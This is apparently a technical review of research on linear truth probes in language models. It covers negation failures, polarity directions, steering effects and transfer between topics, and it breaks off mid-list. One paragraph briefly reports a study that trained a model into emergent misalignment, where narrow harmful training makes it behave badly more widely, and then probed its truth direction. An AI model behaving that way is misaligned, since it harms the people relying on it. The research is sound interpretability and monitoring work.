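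Memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop in the word-pair study. Separating the vocabularies meant discarding every pair with one word in each, which cut the data from 70,679 pairs to 28,295 and left less to train on. According to the study, a random split may also be the more realistic test, because a classifier in practical use will usually have seen at least one of the two words before. That is a reasonable point about a tool that sorts word pairs, but it matters less for a truth probe, where the aim is to learn what the model represents.

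For city statements, the overlap may work against the probe, since each city's two statements have opposite labels. Adding negated statements, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do, creates another way to guess labels from the wording. A flexible classifier could memorise from "Riga is located in Latvia" that the two names belong together, and so label "Riga is not located in Latvia" correctly. Splitting by city-country pair prevents this by keeping a statement and its negation on the same side of the split, though the same city can still appear on both sides with different countries.

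Splitting by city solves that problem, but the same country can then appear on both sides of the split. A program can avoid both problems without discarding anything if it divides the countries into two groups before writing any statements, then picks each city's wrong country from the same group as its correct one.

The number sets are harder to repair. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) divides the words into training and test groups and drops every pair that mixes the two. With 36 of the 45 numbers in the training group and 9 in the test group, this would leave 1,260 training statements and 72 test statements, and discard 648. The leak would remain, because a classifier trained on "eighty-four" would already have a weight for "eighty" when tested on "eighty-one".

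Holding out all the eighties and nineties would prevent a text classifier from learning those weights, but 144 of the 306 test statements would compare two numbers from the same decade. The classifier could judge these by the units alone and guess the rest, which would still give it about 74% accuracy. Separating the units as well, for example by testing only on eighties and nineties that end in five to nine, leaves 90 test statements. It is simpler to train a probe on number comparisons and test it on another topic, such as Spanish vocabulary, where Garg's wording-only classifier does no better than guessing.

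## Which features other than truth can a single sentence frame teach a probe?

A wording-only baseline cannot detect a probe's reliance on features that the language model computes. Several of these features may match truth on city statements. For example, a true statement is usually more probable than a false one, and the two names in it are usually more closely associated. A researcher can detect that a probe relies on such a feature only by testing the probe on statements where the feature and truth disagree. The simplest way to produce these statements is to add "not" to the frame.

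### Plausible text

Language models are trained to predict text, so their activations probably carry information about how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely this probability follows truth in their datasets by correlating the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives each statement with the statement's truth label.

The last column of the table shows the accuracy, calculated from each correlation r, of a rule that labels the more probable half of the statements true. The calculation assumes that the log probabilities of true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, so the centre of each curve is r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations from the cut-off. For the city statements, this distance is 0.85 / √(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 1.61, which puts about 95% of each curve on the correct side.

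| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Approximate accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 | over 99% |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 | 3% |

The correlations are negative for negated statements because "not" has little effect on which country the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe for plausibility would therefore do very well on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones.

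Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset, called "likely", whose texts vary in plausibility without regard to truth. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens without a prompt. They ended each text with either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. One likely text is a market research blurb about knitted sweaters that breaks off after "the latent demand outlook for". In an unlikely one, a programmer has "installed python 3.7 together".

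Probes trained to tell likely texts from unlikely ones did well on the Spanish statements, where plausibility and truth nearly coincide. They did worse than guessing on other datasets, especially those where the two are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent information relevant to truth beyond plausibility. But the comparison is imperfect, because the deciding token comes last in a likely or unlikely text, while in a city statement a full stop follows the surprising country. A model could represent a surprising token along one direction and a sentence containing one along another, and the "likely" probes would find only the first. The negated statements are a better test, since any measure of plausibility should get most of them wrong.

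The "likely" direction was surprisingly good at changing the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two Spanish statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, scaled to turn the average false activation in the probe's training data into the average true one, or the average unlikely activation into the average likely one for the "likely" set. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. Subtracting the direction tests the reverse change. The table gives the effects for difference-in-means probes.

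| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| likely | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 70B model, the "likely" direction turned false answers into true ones more effectively than the direction from the city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and plausibility in the Spanish statements may explain this, but they leave the question open. The result also depends on the type of probe. Logistic regression on the same "likely" texts gave a direction with almost no effect in the 13B model (0.05 and 0.08).

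Repeating the experiment on negated Spanish statements would help explain the result. If the direction works by making a statement seem more plausible, adding it in that test should push the model towards FALSE. Until someone runs the test, a strong effect on Spanish statements without negation is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

### Close association

Association is a relation between two names, while plausibility is a property of a whole text. Scrambling the words of a sentence about Beijing and China makes the text implausible, but the two names are as closely associated as before. Adding "not" doesn't change the association either.

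Marks and Tegmark propose that a model may represent association before it represents truth. As evidence, they plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations and compared the direction that separates true from false city statements with the direction that separates true from false negated ones. The two directions are opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles by layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

This pattern is expected if the early layers represent a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones, and later layers represent a feature that correlates with truth in both. Any feature that ignores "not" would produce the same pattern, so the plots don't establish that the early feature is association. Marks and Tegmark mention another candidate, "accurate factual recall".

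The number comparisons show a similar progression across model sizes. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements group by surface details such as whether they contain "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature that tracked only whether the first number is larger would produce this pattern. In the 70B model, the directions match. Marks and Tegmark take this progression as a sign that larger models represent more abstract features.

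### How probes fail on "not"

Before these datasets existed, researchers already knew that truth probes had trouble with negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network classifiers for the model LLaMA 30b. They negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

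They first trained probes on affirmative statements from every topic except the one they were testing. In a second round they added the affirmative statements from the test topic and the negated statements from the other topic that had them. A probe tested on negated facts had then been trained on the same facts without "not" and on 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives accuracies at three layers, counted from the end of the model.

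| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Negated facts | None | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Negated facts | Companies | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Companies | None | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Negated companies | None | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Negated companies | Facts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

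Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate is "true and contains no negation". (Others involve common belief, which negated statements can't separate from truth.) A probe for that feature would label every negated statement false and be right about half of the time. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, which is about 18% of the time. The probes' accuracies of 37% to 41% lie between these two predictions, so they may have mixed several features.

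The second round is weak evidence that negated examples don't help. The affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 statements, mostly about capitals, so the 550 negated ones make up about 3% of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more negated examples would produce better probes.

Yetman (2025) defends the method against this criticism in *Representation in large language models*, arguing that "not all correlations are spurious." If a probe detects something that correlates with truth, the activations still carry information about truth, though indirectly. Similarly, neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This defence is fair for a probe used only on affirmative statements. But if adding "not" reverses the correlation, the probe's score is informative only to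 someone who already knows whether the sentence is negated. In an equal mixture of affirmative and negated statements, the two correlations can cancel out.

Statements built from tables make the test cleaner because the cities and neg_cities datasets differ only in their sentence frame. Garg compares the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes with that of a text classifier trained and tested on the same datasets.

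| Training data | Test data | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | neg_cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The text classifier falls below 0.50 on the negated cities because it has memorised some of the pairs, and "not" reverses their labels. The 13B probe classifies three quarters of the negated statements correctly, so it must detect something besides association. The 70B probe does hardly better than the text classifier.

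Marks and Tegmark found that probes on larger models transfer better on average, but a probe trained on cities does much worse on neg_cities when it uses the larger model. Scale does help with the number comparisons, where the 13B probe gets almost every "smaller than" statement wrong and the 70B probe is right slightly more than half the time.

### Why the scores reverse

A small calculation shows how a probe can be perfect in one frame and entirely wrong in its opposite. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that an activation has two numbers:

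activation = (a·t, b·t·p)

The first number depends only on truth and lies along the general axis. The second lies along the polarity axis, where true and false statements swap sides if they contain "not". The constants a and b set how far the activations spread along each axis.

For city statements, the product t·p is +1 when the city is in the country named, which happens in true affirmative statements and false negated ones. The polarity axis therefore has the same values as association would, so statements in these two frames can't separate the polarity axis from association.

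A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds true ones at (a, b) and false ones at (−a, −b). The difference is (2a, 2b), which points in the same direction as (a, b). With (a, b) as the weights, the score of any statement is

a·(a·t) + b·(b·t·p) = (a² + b²·p)·t

For affirmative statements this is (a² + b²)·t, which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is (a² − b²)·t, which has the wrong sign if b is larger than a. The table shows the case a = 1 and b = 2.

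| Statement | Label | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on both frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan. | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in China. | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Tokyo is not in China. | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Tokyo is not in Japan. | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Testing it on more held-out affirmative statements would not reveal this failure.

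When a probe is trained on both frames in equal numbers, the values along the polarity axis cancel, so the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The probe then uses only the general axis and labels all four statements correctly.

The proportion of negated statements in the training set matters. If a share q of both the true and the false training statements is negated, the average along the polarity axis shrinks from b to b·(1 − 2q), and the score of a negated statement becomes (a² − b²·(1 − 2q))·t. With a = 1 and b = 2, the score has the right sign only if q is above 3/8. At 3%, roughly the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's second round, the score is about −2.8·t, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

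Other kinds of probe need fewer negated examples. In this noise-free case, logistic regression would converge to the general axis with any number of them. Real activations are noisy, but this difference may partly explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's neural networks improved at all.

### Two directions for truth

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations of several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction separates true from false for a wide variety of statements, while the separation along the other depends on polarity, that is, whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, which explains why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed.

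The same account fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw. In the calculation, affirmative statements separate along (a, b) and negated ones along (a, −b). The cosine of the angle between these directions is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

Two directions are opposite when their cosine is −1, at right angles when it is 0, and the same when it is 1. The cosine is close to −1 when b is much larger than a, −0.6 in the worked example, 0 when a and b are equal, and close to 1 when b is much smaller than a. If b fell steadily relative to a, the directions would therefore go from nearly opposite, through a right angle, to nearly aligned.

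Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that learns the general direction from both affirmative and negated statements. It labels 94% of simple statements correctly, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A reader there asked whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model or a combination of others, such as one that agrees with truth in English and reverses in French. Bürger answered that they could not rule out a combination. In the direction's favour, it still works on new topics and kinds of statement, and on sentences that end in "!" instead of a full stop.

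Training a probe on opposite frames removes only the features that reverse between those frames. Suppose that activations have a truth axis with the value a·t, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, a polarity axis that reverses under negation, and a third axis with the value c·t in English and −c·t in French. Training on affirmative and negated English statements cancels the polarity axis but leaves the third axis, so a French statement scores (a² − c²)·t.

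### Do opposite frames help in practice?

Marks and Tegmark found that adding neg_cities to cities made probes more accurate on other datasets. Most of the gain came from negated Spanish statements, where the probes reached 96% accuracy in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model. This could just mean that having "not" in the training data helps. Adding smaller_than to larger_than also raised accuracy on the other datasets, which have different topics. That gain is harder to explain this way because neither number frame contains "not".

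Training on both frames didn't always help. In the 70B model, difference-in-means probes trained on both city frames did poorly overall, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. In the 13B model, training on both number frames made the probes more accurate on Spanish statements but weakened their effect on the model's answers. The effect of turning false into true fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

Mixing opposite frames in equal numbers completely removes the link between truth and association, but leaves a weak link between truth and plausibility. True city statements are 0.85 standard deviations above average in log probability, and true negated ones are 0.63 below. If the spread is the same in both datasets, true statements in an equal mix are (0.85 − 0.63) / 2 = 0.11 standard deviations above average. For the Spanish statements, the figure is only 0.03.

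The remedy depends on labels. Contrast-consistent search (Burns et al., 2022) trains a probe without labels to give the two statements in each pair of opposites very different probabilities that add up to about 1. A probe that tracks truth meets this requirement, but so does one that detects the word "not". To hide this difference in wording, the method first normalizes the activations for each frame by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

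Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on their facts and companies datasets, and accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation despite the correction. Marks and Tegmark had more success with city and number pairs. In the larger models, the method was about as accurate as probes trained with labels. A probe trained with labels can't use the word "not" as a shortcut, because it appears equally often in true and false statements.

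### Polarity matters less in later layers

The calculation treats a and b as fixed, but they change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on the plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they scored false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both frames.

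They then measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions.

| Layer | General direction | Polarity direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16 the general direction accounts for more of the variation, and the share of the polarity direction is shrinking.

Variation grows with the square of distance, so the shares at layer 7 imply that b is about √(0.38 / 0.10) ≈ 1.9 times a. This is close to the worked example, in which every negated statement gets the wrong label. At layer 12, a and b are about equal, so a probe trained on affirmative statements would give negated ones a score near zero.

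Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Their result doesn't refute the two-dimensional account, since both directions are present at layer 12, but the weight of each depends on the layer. Reading a later layer may be enough to make a probe work on negated statements, even if its training data contains none.

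An early probe trained on plain city statements must have learned the product of truth and polarity, which for these statements is the same as whether the city and country belong together. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that early layers represent association. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but that can't be quite right here, because the statements are all affirmative and so polarity can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

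The choice of layer might also explain the poor result for LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark read a single layer in each model, and in the 70B model the polarity direction may not yet have faded at that layer. Testing the 70B model's probes on negated cities at each layer would show whether this is the cause, but the largest model Poulis and colleagues examined has only 9 billion parameters.

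## Do probes trained on one table work on another, and does the model use what they find?

A probe that fails on statements containing "not" may still work across topics. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on one kind of statement and running them on every other kind. Some probes trained only on number comparisons almost always correctly classified statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding the probes' directions to the model's activations also changed its answers. These two results are the best evidence that data built from tables can reveal something general.

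### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained probes for LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using five training sets: cities, cities with neg_cities, larger_than, larger_than with smaller_than, and the "likely" texts. They used logistic regression and difference-in-means, and also contrast-consistent search where a set contained pairs of opposites. They tested the probes on their eight table-built datasets and three less uniform ones: the company claims, CommonClaim and CounterFact. The models processed each statement alone, with no instruction to judge whether it was true.

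In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Garg ran wording-only classifiers on the same transfers to check whether wording could explain such results. The table shows the two cases where the probes did well. The probe scores are those Marks and Tegmark reported for difference-in-means probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only (95% interval) | 13B probe | 70B probe |
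|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than and smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities and neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The probe labels about 343 of the 354 Spanish statements correctly, an accuracy of 0.97. By Garg's formula, it recovers (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 94% of the accuracy that wording leaves unexplained.

This is much stronger evidence than the same accuracy on held-out number comparisons. A text classifier reaches 0.99 on those by learning a weight for each number word, but these weights are useless for deciding whether "carne" means "meat". A probe that had learned only the sizes of the two numbers would also fail on translations. The successful probe must detect something that is present in the activations for both kinds of statement and correlates with truth in both.

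The probe may still have found another feature that the model computes for both topics, such as plausibility. In the first row of the table, plausibility matches truth almost perfectly on the test statements, so a plausibility probe would also score well. But number comparisons are unlikely to teach a probe plausibility. In one example from an earlier version of the paper, LLaMA-13B gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". In the second row, plausible statements are mostly false, so a plausibility probe would get nearly all of them wrong. The second test is weaker in that its training data already contains "not", an overlap that the first test doesn't have.

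Neither result means that a probe works on every dataset, because the 70B probe that scored 0.99 on negated translations did poorly on average across the test sets.

### Separation without labels

A probe is trained with labels, so the direction it finds may account for very little of the variation in the activations. Principal component analysis works without labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Marks and Tegmark plotted each dataset along its first two components and only then coloured the points by whether the statements were true.

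In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements form visibly separate groups in the table-built datasets, partly because sentences with the same structure and subject differ in little besides their truth. The first component of the city statements in the 13B model also separates true from false statements in other datasets, including less uniform ones, which is more informative. The separation appears over a few early to middle layers, and later for statements that combine two facts.

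In the 7B model, by contrast, number comparisons group by surface features such as the word "eighty". Truth may still explain a smaller part of the variation, so the plot alone doesn't show that the 7B model lacks a truth direction.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a similar difference between small and large models, including newer models. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements from six topics and counted the topics on which the probes also worked for negated statements.

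| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Llama-3.1-8B matches the older 13B model, so the trend may depend on how capable a model is rather than its size. Counting topics as passes or failures also doesn't show how close the failures were.

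The best layer for reading truth can depend on the kind of statement. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 other datasets of combined statements and facts on open-ended topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the 14 datasets peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on the simple statements. In Gemma-2-9B, logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer, while Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which models polarity separately, was stable from layer 21. A transfer test that reads only one layer, as Marks and Tegmark's does, can therefore understate what a model represents.

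### Making the model answer TRUE

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model might not use it. In the experiment from the previous section, Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does by adding a probe's direction to the activations in several layers (7 to 13 in LLaMA-13B) while the model labelled a Spanish statement TRUE or FALSE.

They scored the effect with a measure called the normalized indirect effect. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. For false statements, the effect is

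effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

The denominator is the normal gap between true and false statements, so an effect of 1 means the change closes the whole gap. For true statements, they subtract the direction and swap true and false in the formula.

The effect can exceed 1. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-13B went from answering TRUE with a probability of 77% to answering FALSE with a probability of 92%. If the two answers took up all the probability, D fell by 1.38, from 0.54 to −0.84. The reported effect of 1.41 then implies a normal gap in D of about 0.98 between true and false statements, so D was about −0.44 for ordinary false statements. The model therefore rejected true statements more confidently after the change (92%) than it normally rejected false ones (about 72%).

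The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of probe. The following values come from an earlier version of the paper, which also tested the original LLaMA-13B. (Some of the LLaMA-2 values differ slightly from those in the final version.)

| Training data | Probe | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
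| cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| cities | Difference in means | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| cities and neg_cities | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| cities and neg_cities | Contrast-consistent search | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| cities and neg_cities | Difference in means | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The opening example with small and large cities shows how two accurate probes can differ this much. Truth moved an activation 4 to the right, and logistic regression gave the direction (1, −1), which cancels out city size. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. In the example, raising the score from −2 to 2 takes a step of (2, −2), which moves the activation only half as far to the right as truth does and also moves it along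 the second axis. The difference-in-means step is (4, 0), the full distance. If the model's answer depended only on the first number, the effect would be 0.5 for the logistic regression step and 1 for the difference-in-means step.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that difference in means finds directions more closely tied to the model's answers. However, the difference between the averages includes every feature that differs between true and false training statements, which for the city statements means plausibility and association as well as truth. Adding all of them at once should have a large effect whichever one the model uses, so a large effect doesn't show that the direction measures only truth.

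### Why accuracy and effect can move apart

Adding smaller_than to larger_than made the 13B model's probes more accurate on other topics but weakened their effect on its answers. Both can happen because accuracy depends mainly on the probe's direction, while the effect also depends on the length of the step along it.

The model with two axes used earlier for negation can explain both changes. Suppose that true and false number comparisons differ by 2a along a general truth axis and by 2b along an axis that reverses between "larger than" and "smaller than". Training on larger_than alone gives the step (2a, 2b). Training on both kinds of statement cancels the second component and leaves (2a, 0), which is shorter but lies along the truth axis. In the 13B model, a probe trained on larger_than gets only 7% of "smaller than" statements right, which suggests that b is larger than a and that most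 of the step disappears. In the 70B model, the two kinds separate along the same direction, so there is little to cancel, and the effects hardly changed.

If this explanation is right, the 13B model's answers about Spanish words depended partly on the axis that reverses. This is possible because the Spanish test statements are all affirmative, and an axis that tracks truth only in some frames can still help the model answer correctly in the affirmative frame.

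For cities, adding the negated statements raised the false-to-true effect in the 13B model from 0.77 to 0.85. Cancellation alone can't explain this increase. It would only be weaker for cities, since the city probe already gets 75% of negated statements right.

### What the causal test leaves open

Every effect in these tables comes from one sentence frame, "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." The test does show an effect across topics, since in the 70B model a direction learned from number comparisons is enough to reverse the model's verdicts on true Spanish statements. But the frame is affirmative, so the test can't show that the same intervention would make the model accept a false negation.

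Marks and Tegmark swapped single activations between a true and a false prompt and found that the 70B model stores information about the whole statement at the final punctuation mark for city statements but not for Spanish ones. Yet adding a truth direction at the end of a Spanish statement still changes the model's answers. The intervention may therefore supply a signal that later layers can use but that the model doesn't normally store at that position. If so, the result shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that it relies on the direction without the intervention.

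Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) used *MURANO*, a software framework for experiments on model activations, to repeat the test for the direction learned from both city frames in LLaMA-2-13B. They obtained effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. They also compared 24 probe accuracies, from two kinds of probe, two training sets and six test sets. These matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two accuracies in such tables may reflect details of the set-up. The rerun used the same model and sentence frame, so it confirms the original measurement but does not show whether the result holds in newer models.

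### Tests on newer models

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) changed the activations of Llama 3 8B while it completed sentences about which language a person speaks. They measured the probability of the correct language, whereas Marks and Tegmark asked for a TRUE or FALSE label. This probability was about 4.5 times lower when the sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. They then subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones at layer 11, and added three times the result at every token. This generally raised the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

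This is a more natural use of a truth direction than labelling statements. But the direction came from the same relation as the test sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that a direction learned on another topic would work. Adding a direction that represents the association between a person and a language, rather than truth, might also raise the probability of the correct answer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares general directions, which separate true from false across several domains, with domain-specific ones. The researchers added each kind of direction to the output of layer 15 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the gap between the log probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. The domain-specific directions had a much larger effect, so a model can have a general truth direction that explains only a small part of how it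 answers. The effect also grew with the model's initial confidence, which means the intervention mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured rather than correcting wrong ones. According to the paper, a general direction may be enough for monitoring a model, but changing its behaviour reliably seems to require specific ones.

Other researchers now use Marks and Tegmark's statements as standard training data. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained logistic regression probes for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on 800 true and 800 false statements from the collection. They chose the layers partly by testing probes on datasets left out of training, one at a time, so the layers were selected partly for transfer. They acknowledge that the probes may track something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as coherence or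 how likely a statement is to appear in text.

They also found that further training can rotate the truth direction. They trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. At layer 56, the truth directions of the normal and misaligned models had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Even after a rotation this large, the old direction can still classify well if the activations for true and false statements stay far enough apart along it. In *Social Priors*, for example, one fixed direction worked in all 15 retrained versions of Qwen3-32B, but researchers can't assume a direction will work in a new version without testing it.

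The clearest evidence against a universal direction comes from question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several tasks and compared their directions. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions. "Orthogonal" overstates this result, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.4 would indicate a substantial shared part. The poor transfer is a problem for anyone who wants a single probe for all tasks, but it doesn't contradict the transfer from numbers to Spanish. Judging an answer to a question is a different task from judging a complete statement, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude judging answers from what they mean by truth. The paper's main results also come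 from the last layer, where earlier work found truth harder to read than in the middle layers.

### Why a shared direction might arise in training

Models learn to predict text without being given truth labels. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a truth signal helps them do this because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can adjust its prediction of what comes next.

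They measured how much this helps in an artificial language. Each example contains two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise the program replaces both answers with random ones. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which case applies reduces the average prediction error on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

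This is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the small benefit in the second case was enough for small models to learn a truth signal.

The signal comes from a comparison between the answer in the text and the answer the model has memorised. In a simplified version of their one-layer model, a subject contributes its memorised answer minus itself, and an answer contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. For France and Paris, the total is

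(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

For France and Rome, it is

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

For the false statement, the four parts don't cancel. If each has length 1 and they are at right angles to each other, their total has length 2. The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. Suppose the rest of the activation also has length 1 and is at right angles to these parts. The full length is then 1 for the true statement and √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.2 for the false one, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the rest at 1 in the true case and shrinks it to about 0.45 in the false case. A linear probe can detect this difference. The difference also makes the model more confident in its memorised answer to the second question after a true statement than after a false one.

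In the main experiment, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. A linear probe could separate true from false statements only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after false statements. Small transformers trained on CounterFact sentences went through the same two stages.

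The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 71,274 labelled mentions of events in 2,913 news articles, with 2.1% of the mentions marked as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so in "No one was injured" the injury counts as false even if the sentence is true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, but not whether false claims do.

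The theory gives a reason why topics might share a direction. If a false claim about the moon makes a false claim about the Earth more likely, one signal for both is more useful than two. Ravfogel and colleagues haven't shown that training produces such a shared signal, because they trained each CounterFact model on one relation at a time and left generalisation between relations to future work. The proposed mechanism also doesn't fit number comparisons well, because it checks a statement against a single memorised answer, and "Seventy-four is larger than" has many correct endings. The transfer from numbers to Spanish words is therefore still unexplained.

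## What does uniform wording cost when sentences become more natural?

The transfer results so far come mostly from short sentences in a handful of frames, but ordinary text expresses the same fact in many ways. A writer may say that Paris is in France, call it the French capital, or mention its location in passing in a longer sentence. A probe trained on one frame might fail on these other wordings even though the model still represents whether they are true. Alternatively, the model's representation of truth might be weaker for unusual sentences, in which case even a new probe trained on them would do badly. To tell these problems apart, researchers have to test the original probe on the reworded statements without retraining it, and also train a new probe on them. Testing whether varied training data gives a better probe requires changing the training data while keeping the test data the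 same.

### Harder wrong values in the same frames

In 2025, Servedio and colleagues made four objections to Azaria and Mitchell's table-built statements:

- Fixed frames limit the variety of language in the training data.
- The sentences come from a table rather than from the model, so a true statement may be one that the model would hardly ever write.
- The model may never have learned some of the facts.
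- Some properties have few possible values. An element's standard state is solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of dozens of countries.

They also point out that random wrong values are often absurd, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Their first new dataset keeps the frames but uses fewer facts and more believable wrong values. To choose them, they use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

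perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one quarter, the sentence has a perplexity of 4. More plausible sentences have lower perplexity. For each true statement, the program takes these steps:

1. It fills the frame with every other value of the property, which gives a list of false candidates alongside the true statement.
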